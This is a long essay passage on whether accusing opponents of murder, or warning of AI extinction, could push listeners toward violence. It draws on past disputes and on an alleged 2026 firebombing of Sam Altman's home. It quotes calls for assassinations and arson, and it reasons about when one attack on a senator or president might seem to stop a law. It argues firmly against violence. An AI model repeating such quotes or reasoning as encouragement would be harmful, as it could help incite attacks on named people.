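Kramer had evidence of delay. At a hearing, a congressman had told Fauci that 11 of the 24 drugs Fauci's own committee ranked as high priority were not yet in trials. Fauci blamed "confounding delays that no one can help" and said researchers had to plan and carry out trials correctly. Kramer wanted a few moderately sized trials and the quick release of "anything that remotely passes muster". But in the same letter he quoted a doctor who called AZT, the main AIDS drug of the time, a poison.

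Nobody is known to have physically attacked Fauci over AIDS drugs. He and Kramer became friends, and according to Democracy Now! he credited Kramer and the protest group ACT UP with speeding up drug testing. The accusation of murder may have helped, but Kramer's allies were also lobbying, marching and occupying offices, so it is impossible to say how much it added.

ACT UP San Francisco used Kramer's accusation to make almost the opposite complaint. In a flyer also titled *An Open Letter to Dr. Anthony Fauci*, which cites research from 1995, the group quoted the accusation and added that Fauci "should be put before a firing squad". It believed that AIDS drugs were poison and that Fauci was killing patients by testing the drugs.

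The worst intimidation came in a dispute over Provenge, a treatment for advanced prostate cancer. In March 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 13 to 4 that it worked. Two of the dissenters, the cancer specialists Howard Scher and Maha Hussain, then wrote to the agency to explain their doubts. Goldberg (2007) reported in *Advisors Voted For Provenge Approval Despite Fundamental Flaws In Trials* that the trials had failed to meet their main goal. The case for approval depended on an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned. Scher thought the apparent gain in survival could be due to chance. In May the FDA asked for more data.

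Thomas Farrington, who led a protest in Washington, estimated how many men would die because of the delay. Prostate cancer killed 27,000 American men a year and the delay would last at least two years, so "you're talking 54,000 deaths". He was assuming that the drug would have saved every one of them. But in the trial that had impressed the advisers, men on Provenge lived a median of 4.5 months longer than men on a placebo. Even if all 54,000 had been eligible, the delay would have taken roughly 20,000 years of life, a serious loss, from men who would soon have died anyway.

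Scher and Hussain received threats, and Scher spoke at a cancer conference with three bodyguards beside him. *The Provenge Brawl* (2007) reproduces press reports that one email to Scher had the word "murder" in its subject line. According to Reuters, a doctor at the American Cancer Society was so intimidated that he removed a sceptical article from his blog. Nobody established who had sent the threats. Patients were angry, and so were investors in Dendreon, the company that made Provenge. A financial journalist who advised selling Dendreon's shares got at least 100 hostile emails.

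A larger trial later found that Provenge extended survival by about four months, and the FDA approved it in April 2010. On that evidence the protesters were right that the drug helped, though nobody had properly shown this by 2007, as Scher and Hussain said.

### Golden rice

Scientists engineered golden rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and weakens their resistance to infection. Greenpeace has long campaigned against golden rice and other genetically modified crops.

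In June 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates, about a third of those then living, signed an open letter telling Greenpeace to stop campaigning against Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to provide vitamin A. They wrote that vitamin A deficiency causes one to two million preventable deaths a year, and asked how many poor people must die "before we consider this a 'crime against humanity'" (Support Precision Agriculture, *Laureates Letter Supporting Precision Agriculture (GMOs)*, 2016).

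The laureates phrased their accusation as a question. The same week, Reason stated it outright in the headline *100 Nobel Laureates Demand that Greenpeace Stops Killing Poor Children*. By 2023 Richard Roberts, a biologist and one of the letter's organisers, was saying that Greenpeace's opposition was "literally killing people", according to Times Higher Education's *Nobelist* (2023).

The laureates' figure for deaths was out of date, partly because many countries had started giving children vitamin capsules. Gretchen Stevens and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2015 that vitamin A deficiency had caused about 106,000 child deaths in 2013. Even that number includes children who would never have eaten golden rice. In a more careful estimate in 2014, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that a decade of delay in India alone had led to the loss of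 about 1.4 million years of life.

Greenpeace replied that it wasn't to blame, because golden rice had "failed as a solution" (EcoWatch, *Greenpeace to Nobel Laureates*). This was a strong answer at the time, since no country had yet approved the rice for farmers to grow, and its developers had reported in 2014 that it yielded less than the local varieties they were trying to match. The agricultural scientists Angelika Hilbeck and Hans Herren added, in ENSSER's *Who is to blame for the failure of GM golden rice?* (2016), that hardly any of the laureates had a record of research on farming or hunger.

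Greenpeace's answer has become weaker since the laureates wrote their letter, when there was no finished product to block. The Philippines approved golden rice for commercial growing in 2021, but a court there halted it in 2024 after Greenpeace and local farmers' groups sued.

No violence against Greenpeace staff seems to have followed the accusation. In the best-known attack of the dispute, protesters tore up a field trial of the rice in the Philippines in 2013.

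### DDT and Rachel Carson

In *Silent Spring* (1962), the American biologist Rachel Carson described how DDT and other insecticides were killing birds and fish. Ten years later the United States banned nearly all uses of DDT. Because DDT also kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria, some of Carson's critics hold her responsible for millions of deaths. A character in Michael Crichton's 2004 novel *State of Fear* says that banning DDT "killed more people than Hitler". In 2007 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that also accuses the FDA of *Deadly Overcaution*, set up a website that blamed Carson's "false alarm" for malaria around the world.

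Their favourite example is Sri Lanka, where spraying helped reduce malaria from nearly three million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The government then stopped spraying, and by 1969 there were about half a million cases a year.

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway found in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that this story didn't support the accusation. Sri Lanka stopped spraying because it seemed to have beaten malaria. When the disease returned, the country went back to DDT, but mosquitoes had become resistant, so it switched to another insecticide. Farmers had encouraged resistance by spraying crops with DDT, a danger Carson had warned about. She hadn't asked governments to stop fighting malaria. The American ban left other countries free to use DDT and manufacturers free to export it. A 2001 treaty that restricts the chemical worldwide still allows it for disease control.

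Carson's critics have some evidence that environmental concern cost lives. From the 1980s, many aid donors were reluctant to pay for DDT. South Africa replaced it with another insecticide in 1996, partly for environmental reasons, and malaria cases rose several-fold before it brought DDT back in 2000. It is reasonable to criticize the officials who made those decisions, but this evidence doesn't show that Carson killed millions of people by objecting to careless spraying in 1962.

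Carson died of cancer in 1964, decades before the accusation became popular, so it could not have led anyone to attack her. We can learn a lot from her case about how badly people can get a counterfactual wrong, but nothing about whether such accusations lead to violence.

### Social murder and the killing of Brian Thompson

Friedrich Engels took the phrase "social murder" from English workers' newspapers and used it in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). He argued that when society puts people where they are bound to die early, knows that they will die and lets the conditions continue, "its deed is murder just as surely as the deed of the single individual". His evidence included figures from Liverpool in 1840, where the average age at death was 35 for the gentry and professional classes and 15 for labourers, though infant deaths pulled both averages down.

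Engels accused the ruling class of murder rather than any one person. He wrote that this kind of murder looks like natural death "because no man sees the murderer". Readers who agree with him may still disagree about whether any individual mill owner is guilty.

On 4 December 2024 Luigi Mangione shot Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the American health insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a Manhattan hotel. Mangione admitted the shooting in court in August 2026, when he pleaded guilty to federal stalking charges. He still faces a murder charge in New York, and his lawyers will argue on 10 December that the state can't prosecute him for the same shooting. A federal judge is due to sentence him on 18 December, according to *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month* (Miller, 2026).

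Most of the evidence about his motives comes from his notebook and a note he was carrying when police arrested him. In an August 2024 notebook entry quoted by ABC17 News, he wrote that he felt no doubt about "whether it's right/justified" and added, "The target is insurance. It checks every box." In the note, addressed "to the Feds", he called insurers "parasites" and wrote that "it had to be done", according to CBS News. Prosecutors argue that he wanted to bring about "revolutionary change to the healthcare industry", according to Fortune (2025).

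Mangione had never been a UnitedHealthcare customer. Prosecutors say the ammunition bore the words "delay", "deny" and "depose", which resemble a phrase critics use for how insurers avoid paying claims (Gioino, 2026, *Luigi Mangione pleads guilty in killing of UnitedHeathcare CEO*). So withheld care was part of his grievance. But in the excerpts of his writing that prosecutors and journalists have published, he writes about greed and profit, and doesn't call insurers murderers or mention Engels.

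Mangione had read some of the industry's critics. His note names "Rosenthal" and "Moore" as people who had exposed its corruption, probably the journalist Elisabeth Rosenthal and the filmmaker Michael Moore. Moore's 2007 film *Sicko* includes Linda Peeno's 1996 testimony to Congress that, as a doctor working for an insurer, she had caused a man's death by refusing him an operation. If Mangione saw the film, he had heard someone say that insurers kill patients, but that would not come close to showing that the film made him a killer.

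Sympathisers made the accusation explicitly only after Thompson was dead. Within two weeks, an anonymous donor to a legal defence fund wrote that "Denying healthcare coverage to people is murder" and called the shooting "justifiable homicide", according to Prospect. In April 2026 the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker cited Engels on a *New York Times* podcast and said Thompson had been "engaging in a tremendous amount of social murder". Mediaite's *Hasan Piker Sparks Fury With NY Times Podcast Praise of Theft* took this as a defence of support for the killing.

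In an interview the previous autumn, however, Piker had described the shooting as "adventurism", a term on the left for reckless action by individuals, and said he would always call that wrong. Hot Air's *Hasan Piker* (2025), a post on a blog hostile to him, reproduces the exchange. A person can believe both that the dead man was a murderer and that shooting him was wrong, but a listener who hears only the first claim hears a reason to excuse the shooter.

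The columnist Guy Benson answered that Mangione's crime was "Murder murder, as opposed to what he calls social murder", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Unsurprising that Hasan Piker justifies UnitedHealthcare CEO killing* (2026). Neither Piker nor the donor showed how many patients died because UnitedHealthcare refused a claim, or what Thompson knew about them. A 2009 study by Harvard researchers linked about 45,000 American deaths a year to lack of insurance, but it did not measure deaths from refused claims. Some refusals surely do lead to deaths, and an insurer that breaks a promise to pay for treatment has failed in a duty it was paid to perform, which could justify a lawsuit or a prosecution.

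Sympathy for Mangione was common. An Emerson College poll in December 2024 found that 17 percent of American voters thought the killing acceptable, including 41 percent of those under 30. Rosen, in *Sympathy for a Killer*, found that nearly a quarter of people in another survey felt at least somewhat sympathetic to him. Soon after the shooting, "wanted" posters with the names and faces of other health insurance executives appeared in Manhattan. Sympathy isn't the same as a willingness to kill, but anyone who was willing could learn from the posters whom to look for.

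### Abortion

Opponents of abortion in the United States used similar posters decades earlier. But they accuse doctors of killing unborn children directly, not by delaying or withholding anything, and they often name the doctors.

In 1992 activists in Alabama distributed a "wanted" poster showing David Gunn, a doctor who performed abortions. The next year Michael Griffin shot him dead outside a clinic in Florida. Paul Hill, a former minister, then circulated a statement saying it was justifiable to kill such doctors, and in 1994 he killed the doctor John Britton and his escort, James Barrett. By 2022 the National Abortion Federation, which represents clinics, had counted 11 murders, including those of four doctors.

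The killers' explanations link the accusation to the violence much more closely than anything Mangione is known to have written. Hill said he had acted to protect unborn children. So did Scott Roeder, who shot the Kansas doctor George Tiller in 2009. Tiller's opponents had called him a "baby killer" for years, including on national television. Roeder told the jury that if nobody stopped Tiller, babies would continue to die.

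Yet very few people who believe abortion is murder have ever hurt anyone. In a *Los Angeles Times* poll in 2000, 57 percent of Americans said they considered it murder, and more than half of them still thought the woman should be able to decide. The main anti-abortion organisations condemned Tiller's killing.

In 2002 a US federal appeals court ruled against activists who had put doctors on "wanted"-style posters after other doctors had appeared on similar ones and then been killed. Although none of the posters included an instruction to shoot anyone, the judges held that, after those killings, a doctor who saw his own name on one could reasonably take it as a threat.

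### When violence followed

In these disputes, the harshness of the accusation was a poor predictor of what happened next. Kramer called Fauci a murderer in a newspaper, and the two ended up as friends. Farrington seems to have called nobody a murderer, but he attributed 54,000 deaths to delay, and the doctors on the other side of that dispute needed bodyguards. An advocate's opponents may be threatened even if he avoids the word "murder".

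Naming a person doesn't explain the difference by itself either, since newspapers named Fauci, Scher and Hussain. Other features of the accusations may matter more, such as whether they convince a listener that killing one person would save others.

The Thompson case is the most worrying precedent for Andreessen's charge because it concerns deaths from withheld care, but the best-documented uses of "murder" came after the shooting. They show that people will use the accusation to excuse a killing, which could encourage another, but they don't show that it led to this one. The link is much stronger for abortion, where the killers themselves gave the accusation as their reason.

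These cases are also a biased sample. People remember a dispute because it was famous or because somebody died, and no one has counted the quarrels over hospital budgets or road safety in which one side called the other killers and no violence followed. A few peaceful cases don't prove that an accusation is safe, because if one campaign in twenty led to a killing, a sample of four campaigns would include no killing about four times out of five.

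## Which parts of each message could push a listener toward violence

The men who killed abortion doctors thought each death would keep particular babies alive. Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone, or that slowing it will kill millions of patients, might reason the same way if he can identify a target and thinks an attack would help. Hardly anyone will, but books and manifestos can reach millions of people, and a single reader can kill somebody.

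### Two ways to compare messages

Susan Benesch founded the Dangerous Speech Project after noticing that political leaders in very different countries had talked in similar ways before outbreaks of mass violence. She calls speech dangerous if it can make listeners more likely to attack members of another group or approve of such attacks. To judge a message, she considers what it says, who says it, who hears it, the social and historical context, and the medium. Only inflammatory content and a susceptible audience are always necessary for speech to be dangerous.

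Speech can be dangerous in this sense without being hateful or false. Frightened people may see violence as self-defence, and an accurate warning can frighten them as much as a false one. The targets may share an occupation instead of a race or religion, and one person can come to symbolise the whole group. The guide from Benesch's project describes calling speech dangerous as "an educated guess" about the speech's likely effect, and the project doesn't claim to show that speech caused a particular attack.

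Benesch developed her approach mainly for violence between large groups, but an attack on an AI executive or a senator would more likely come from one person acting alone. Terrorism researchers have an account that fits this case better. They compare the Luddites, who smashed knitting frames in 1811, with later attackers such as Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. In such cases, people believed that a technology was doing concentrated harm, saw no legitimate way to stop it, and could identify someone to hold responsible. This theory is built from selected cases, and the three conditions can't be enough to produce violence, because huge numbers of people have the same grievances and never hurt anyone.

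### Comparing the texts

Andreessen's manifesto makes an accusation, so a fair comparison should include an example of AI builders being accused of murder, as well as the extinction warning. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at a conference for effective altruists and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a "fucking murderer", according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Shah chaired the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. He also ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which helps poor countries get medicines.

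| Feature | Andreessen's manifesto | Yudkowsky, Soares and their institute | Stop AI protester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of deaths | No figure; delay "will cost lives" | Everyone | No figure |
| Certainty | No hedging: "any deceleration" | No hedging, if anyone builds superintelligence | No hedging |
| Deadline | None | Before anyone builds it, but no date | None |
| Culprits | Nobody named | The leading AI companies | One man, to his face |
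| Moral label | "a form of murder" | None | "murderer" |
| Enemy list | Mostly ideas, such as "tech ethics" | None | None |
| Disclaimer | Enemies are "not bad people" | Yudkowsky and Soares reject violence | None in the outburst |
| Could one attack seem to prevent the deaths? | Not easily, because a pause would rest on laws, agencies and public opinion | Yes, though other companies would carry on | Only to someone who thinks one trustee is decisive |

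The predicted death toll is far higher for extinction than for delay, but the difference may not matter much to a potential attacker. Someone who would kill one person to save a hundred has enough reason to attack if he believes either prediction. Whether he knows the people at risk probably matters more. Extinction would kill every listener's children. The delay argument is mostly about people who are old or ill, but it is just as personal for a man whose wife has cancer.

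A message's certainty and urgency may do more to push a listener toward violence than the number of deaths it predicts. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who think the world is about to end tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, notes that the Islamic State used visions of the apocalypse to justify its brutality.

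She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and almost none of them have attacked anyone over it, so expecting the end of the world can't be very dangerous by itself. Many of them presumably expect God to end the world, so they have nobody to attack. A person who expects a company to end it, and thinks someone could still prevent that, has more reason to act.

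Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a date, but in 2025 their institute, MIRI, wrote in *The Problem* that it was "uncomfortable ruling out the possibility" that AI more capable than any human would arrive within a year or two. People who believe this may doubt that a treaty can come in time, and they think that nothing can be put right afterwards. The delay argument has no such deadline. If a pause kills people this month, ending it next month still saves the patients who would have died if it had continued.

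A pause in AI development could give people a motive for revenge, which extinction can't because it would leave nobody to take it. A widower who believes that the government blocked his wife's cure might want revenge even if he knows it will save nobody.

Listeners can identify culprits more easily from the extinction warning than from the claim that slowing AI kills people. The Argument's book review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* names OpenAI among the companies trying to build the thing that would kill everyone. There are only a few such companies, and their chief executives are famous.

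The enemies Andreessen lists are mostly abstract, but one that 404 Media quoted, "trust and safety", is also the job title of thousands of people. He also attacks the "credentialed expert" worldview as "unelected, and unaccountable". A reader who accepts this might conclude that there is no legitimate way to stop the experts, which is one of the conditions that terrorism researchers associate with violence. But Andreessen's readers had little reason to lose faith in politics in 2023, when senators were asking for his advice and no government had paused AI development. Opponents of delay can now identify its supporters more easily, since Sanders and Casar have put their names on a bill.

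Calling AI developers or regulators murderers accuses them of ill intent, which neither the prediction of extinction nor the prediction of deaths from delay requires. The Dangerous Speech Project often finds that mass violence is preceded by claims that another group poses a mortal threat, which make killing its members seem necessary. Neither prediction quite fits this pattern. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to do the killing and think its builders are making a terrible mistake, and someone can argue that delay causes deaths while accepting that regulators mean well.

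Andreessen's disclaimer should reassure anyone who reads the whole manifesto, but it comes seven sections after the charge, so a reader who sees only the two famous sentences will miss it. He also doesn't speak against violence, though in 2023 he may not have thought he needed to. Safety advocates often speak against it, and PauseAI requires its members to be peaceful and obey the law. PauseAI says the founders of Stop AI set up their own group because it wouldn't let them organise illegal protests.

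Not everyone disclaims violence, though. The podcaster John Sherman had said that the "proper reaction" to the risks of AI was to burn down the laboratories. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired him in 2025 and parted ways with him soon after the remark came to light, Transformer reported. It accused nobody of murder, but it came closer to recommending violence than anything in the table.

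### Who is speaking and who is listening

Andreessen is rich and influential, but he wrote mainly for people who invest in technology or build it. Most of them were doing well, and there was no pause in AI development for them to fight. In Benesch's terms, he was a powerful speaker whose audience was not very susceptible. A campaign among dying patients would be more worrying, as the threats over Provenge suggest, but nobody has yet organised one against a pause in AI.

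Some of the people who warn of extinction are building the technology themselves. Abrams quotes Altman telling senators that his worst fear was that the industry would do "significant harm to the world", and Musk calling AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". A listener may reasonably find the warning more believable when the builders agree with it, and may also find it more infuriating because they keep building.

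Abrams wants company leaders to rely on facts instead of fear. That is sensible advice for leaders who exaggerate to attract attention, but it doesn't help those who sincerely believe there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe, because that estimate is frightening however calmly they give it.

Some people are already willing to condone attacks on AI executives, and many of them seem to have little interest in extinction. After the attack on Altman's home, Mowshowitz found members of the public cheering in the comments on Instagram. He thought their reasons had nothing to do with extinction, and the reaction reminded him of the sympathy for Thompson's killer. Some people resent AI because they expect to lose their jobs, or resent anyone as rich as Altman. An extinction warning can reach them too, and may give them a nobler reason to support attacks they already wanted to see. Accelerationists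 have also threatened safety advocates, but there is no sign of a comparable crowd that would applaud an attack on those advocates.

### Accusing AI builders of murder and evil

Like the protester who shouted at Shah, the forum contributor who asked advocates to speak of the "evils" of people in the AI industry wanted to blame individuals. He wanted advocates to denounce the industry's workers, including those who do safety work at the companies, as "traitors to our species". He argued that parents naturally denounce anyone they think is threatening their children, so nobody will believe advocates who describe the danger and then stay friends with the people causing it. After the workers had suffered enough shame and ostracism, he wanted to offer them a way back if they became whistleblowers.

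The contributor called for social punishment, not violence. Such moral pressure has sometimes helped to change an industry, as it did with tobacco. But Benesch's project lists questioning people's loyalty as a warning sign, and the contributor called everyone who works in a large industry "traitors," including some people who are easy to find and have no bodyguards.

Others in the discussion objected. One thought it was fair to tell a researcher "the work you're doing is evil" but wrong to call the researcher evil, because that would end any chance of gradually changing his mind. The contributor replied that ten years of polite conversation had achieved nothing. An OpenAI employee who works on AI safety said the discussion, in which people had brought up the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, made him less willing to talk to people with such views. One reply doesn't show how the whole industry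 would react, but it suggests that the tactic could alienate the people it is meant to recruit.

Several contributors went further than the protester without using his word. One said he believed that most people at the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in human history. If superintelligence will kill everyone, that description of the consequences is hard to dispute. But he was also holding thousands of individual employees responsible, which the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not do.

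Mowshowitz asks advocates to stop calling people murderers, and also to stop saying that the laboratories "brought this on themselves" or that violence is the "inevitable result" of failing to stop them. People who say such things, usually after an attack, aren't telling anyone to commit another, but they make violence easier to condone. Benesch's definition covers condoning violence as well as committing it.

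Mowshowitz would still let advocates call the most advanced AI systems weapons of mass destruction if they believe it. One of his readers objected that he couldn't separate cause from blame so neatly, since drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they never intended. The reader has a point, but shouting at a man on a stage that he is to blame still differs in practice from leaving listeners to work out who is.

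Andreessen and the protester make much the same moral accusation, but the protester's is more dangerous because it targets an identifiable person and adds to a prediction that already directs attention to a small group of people. Andreessen's accusation has reached far more readers, but they would have to decide for themselves whom he meant.

### Whether one attack could seem to prevent the deaths

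To think that an attack will save lives, a person has to believe that a particular person or thing is keeping the victims from safety. The extinction warning can easily give that impression, because only a few companies can afford to build the most capable AI, they depend on huge data centers full of scarce chips, and their leaders are well known. A frightened listener might conclude that superintelligence would not be built without those people.

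He would have overlooked the word "anyone" in the book's title. If everyone dies when anyone builds superintelligence, stopping one company saves nobody unless the others stop too. Yudkowsky explained this after the attack on Altman's home. He wrote that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it down, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies, which would also buy the chips.

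Yudkowsky contrasted this with campaigns in which partial success is worth having. Preventing one coal-fired power station from being built keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air. But shutting down five percent of AI research, he argued, wouldn't save five percent of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

A potential attacker might hope to delay AI development or frighten researchers into leaving. Intimidation has sometimes worked in other fields. Animal rights extremists, for example, drove some scientists to abandon their research. But AI companies can offer very high salaries to replace anyone who leaves, and a delay of a few weeks helps only if governments and researchers use it well. Both would be less likely to listen to safety advocates after someone had killed in the advocates' name.

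Someone who believes the delay argument has a less obvious target. No law pauses AI today. If one did, a legislature would have passed it, an agency would enforce it, and much of the public would presumably support it. Killing an official would leave the law in force, and the agency would appoint a replacement. The killing would not persuade the voters who wanted the law, and it might make them angrier.

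But sometimes a single politician decides the outcome. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill, passed by both houses of the legislature, that would have required safety measures from companies developing the largest AI models. If a bill to pause AI were waiting for a president's signature, or if the Senate were evenly split with one senator undecided, an accelerationist might believe that a single death would save millions of patients. He would have a better case for believing this than someone who attacks one of several AI companies.

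An assassin who hoped to stop a bill by killing a president or senator would probably fail. A vice president would take over at once, and a dead senator's colleagues might well pass the bill in their memory. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassinations of national leaders with attempts that failed, often by luck, and found that killing the leader of a democracy didn't produce lasting changes in its institutions. They didn't study individual votes, so their result doesn't rule out that an assassin could stop one bill. Someone desperate for a pause in AI development could likewise see a president with a veto as the only obstacle to it.

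It is less plausible that a single campaigner would be decisive, because people can go on reading his books and repeating his arguments after his death, and killing him may help his cause. An assassin shot Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, while the House of Representatives was still holding up a bill against discrimination in housing. President Johnson signed the bill a week later.

In one respect, the delay argument could tempt a violent person more than the extinction warning does, because each day of delay counts separately. Even if AI would prevent only one percent of deaths, getting it a day earlier would save about 1,700 lives. Someone who accepts that number might think it worthwhile to scare a few officials into ending a pause just a week sooner. Threats can silence people even when they don't change a government's decision, as happened when the American Cancer Society doctor took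 down his article about Provenge.

For now, a potential attacker can find a target more easily in the extinction warning than in the claim that slowing AI kills people. That could change if a legislature came close to pausing AI, and especially if a pause were in force and patients blamed particular officials for keeping it in place.

### "If you believed this, you would use violence"

Some accelerationists tell safety advocates that their peacefulness proves they don't mean what they say. Mowshowitz collected examples after the April attack. One person wrote that if Altman and other AI leaders will probably cause human extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified". Another told advocates who condemn violence to "have the courage of your convictions". A third asked a campaigner, "why don't you go bomb a data center?"

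Some people seem to reason that anyone who believed AI builders would kill everyone would use violence to stop them, so advocates who refuse to use violence must not believe it. Others start from the same idea but conclude that advocates shouldn't talk about extinction at all, because anyone they persuade might become violent. Together, these arguments leave an advocate no acceptable position, since they treat him as a danger to others if he supports violence and as a fraud if he opposes it.

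The same reasoning applies to the delay argument. If Andreessen really believed that people who slow AI were causing millions of deaths, he would use violence against them. He doesn't, so either he is insincere or his manifesto is too dangerous to publish. If anything, the reasoning is stronger against him, because he calls the deaths murder, and most people think force is permissible to stop a murder. Yet hardly anyone tells Andreessen to prove his sincerity by attacking a regulator.

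People don't treat nonviolence as a sign of insincerity in other causes. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills more than seven million people a year, and nobody suspects doctors of secretly doubting this just because they don't attack cigarette executives. A belief that someone is causing many deaths leads to violence only if the believer also thinks violence would be morally permissible and would work. A safety advocate can reject either of those and still be certain that superintelligence would kill everyone.

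Mowshowitz writes that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective", and that it isn't effective. The moral objection doesn't depend on how many lives are at stake. In most legal systems, people may use force to defend others only against an imminent attack, and only when nothing milder would stop it. An AI executive at home isn't about to kill anyone, and governments could still stop the company. A senator who favours a pause is even further from attacking anyone.

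In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky gave another moral reason not to kill. He argued that humans evolved to deceive themselves about the greater good, so they often feel most justified when they are about to do something terrible. A person who finds a clever argument for murder should therefore distrust the argument and keep to the rule against murder. The same reasoning applies to an accelerationist who has worked out how many patients a killing would save.

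The rule against violence is harder to defend if it allows no exceptions. Many philosophers who oppose killing one person to save five would allow killing one to save a billion. Even Nozick, who treated individual rights as very strict, left open whether people might violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". An advocate who says only that violence is always wrong won't convince everyone, so it is important to argue also that violence would fail.

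The essay *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* addresses that claim for readers who judge acts by their consequences. Companies and governments have far more police and guards than safety advocates do, so advocates who turned a debate into a physical fight would quickly lose. Thousands of researchers on several continents are developing AI, and attacks on a few of them would probably push talent and money towards places with better security.

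Evidence from other movements also favours peaceful methods, though less decisively than advocates sometimes suggest. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied major campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Most of those campaigns aimed to bring down a government or win independence, which is very different from asking for a law on AI.

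In 2021 Orazani and colleagues combined the results of experiments in which people read about protests. Peaceful protests made readers somewhat more favourable to the protesters' cause. Violent protests made them slightly less favourable on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. These experiments suggest that violence doesn't increase sympathy for a cause, but they don't show that it reduces it much. As one critic pointed out in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, they also can't measure whether violence frightens opponents into silence.

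None of this would deter someone who thinks he has found a rare case in which violence would succeed. The moral objection still applies to him, and Yudkowsky's 2008 warning was about people who trust their own judgment that their case is an exception.

Some critics reply that Yudkowsky does support violence. In *Time* in 2023, he proposed an international ban on large AI training runs and said governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country defied it. He has defended this by saying that all laws depend on force in the end. A forum post, *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, reproduces his explanation that people who break a law go to jail, and that an effective treaty may require sanctions or even war. He thinks it is more honest to say so openly.

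Most people accept the difference between wanting a law and wanting someone to take the law into his own hands. They can avoid legal punishment by learning what a law forbids and obeying it, but they can't protect themselves that way from a stranger with a petrol bomb. Readers of Yudkowsky's argument objected that governments can also be unpredictable and unjust. That is true, but it doesn't make individual attacks any safer. A careless listener could still come away from the *Time* article thinking that somebody ought to bomb data centres, or take a call for criminal penalties against AI companies as permission to punish them himself.

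Accelerationists who taunt safety advocates for being peaceful take a similar risk and have less excuse, because they are not proposing a law. They probably expect to expose hypocrisy, but their audience may include someone who already believes the extinction warning and is ashamed of having done nothing. The man charged with attacking Altman's home allegedly wrote that he had to "lead by example" to show he was "fully sincere".

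## Threats, attacks and political pressure on each side

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who allegedly wrote about proving his sincerity, of attacking an AI builder. It is the only known such attack in which the attacker's own papers discuss human extinction. Other people have attacked or threatened supporters of AI over data centres or private grievances. There is much less evidence of threats against safety advocates, who have mostly faced pressure from companies and officials.

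### The firebombing at Sam Altman's home

An FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt.

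Moreno-Gama was also carrying a three-part document. In the first part, headed "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be directors, chief executives and investors in AI companies. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama said he would take Altman's survival as a divine sign that Altman should redeem himself. He seems to have emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college that day.

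The passages that Villalobos quotes contain the extinction warning and a call for other people to kill, but they don't call Altman a murderer, though telling him to redeem himself does imply that he has done something terrible. An affidavit of this kind includes only enough to justify an arrest, so the full document may contain other accusations. On the published evidence, though, Moreno-Gama didn't need the word "murder" to find a reason to attack someone.

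The state charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder, attempted arson and other crimes, and he pleaded not guilty on 5 May, as Rodriguez reported for the Associated Press. He also faces one federal count of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and one of possessing an unregistered firearm, because federal law classifies a Molotov cocktail as a firearm. The US attorney for the district said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials, according to ABC News (2026).

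By June the police were looking for a possible accomplice. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that a young woman phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. A housekeeper later found a gun in a room registered to him. A request for a late checkout is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the police hadn't identified the caller.

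His lawyer said at a hearing in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of a trial, but that the defence wasn't asking for it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. If the lawyer is right, the illness may help explain why he acted when almost everyone who shares his fear does not. His beliefs about AI, rather than the illness, explain why he would have chosen Altman.

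Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public forum on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence, although someone had flagged one as "ambiguous", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to the same article, Stop AI said he introduced himself on its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told yes, and posted nothing more.

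Those rules probably kept him from recruiting anyone on the forums, but they couldn't affect what he did after he read the forums and left. The Wall Street Journal later reported that his online messages had called for "Luigi-ing" technology executives, a reference to the killing of Brian Thompson, so he had a recent example in mind as well as a prediction about AI.

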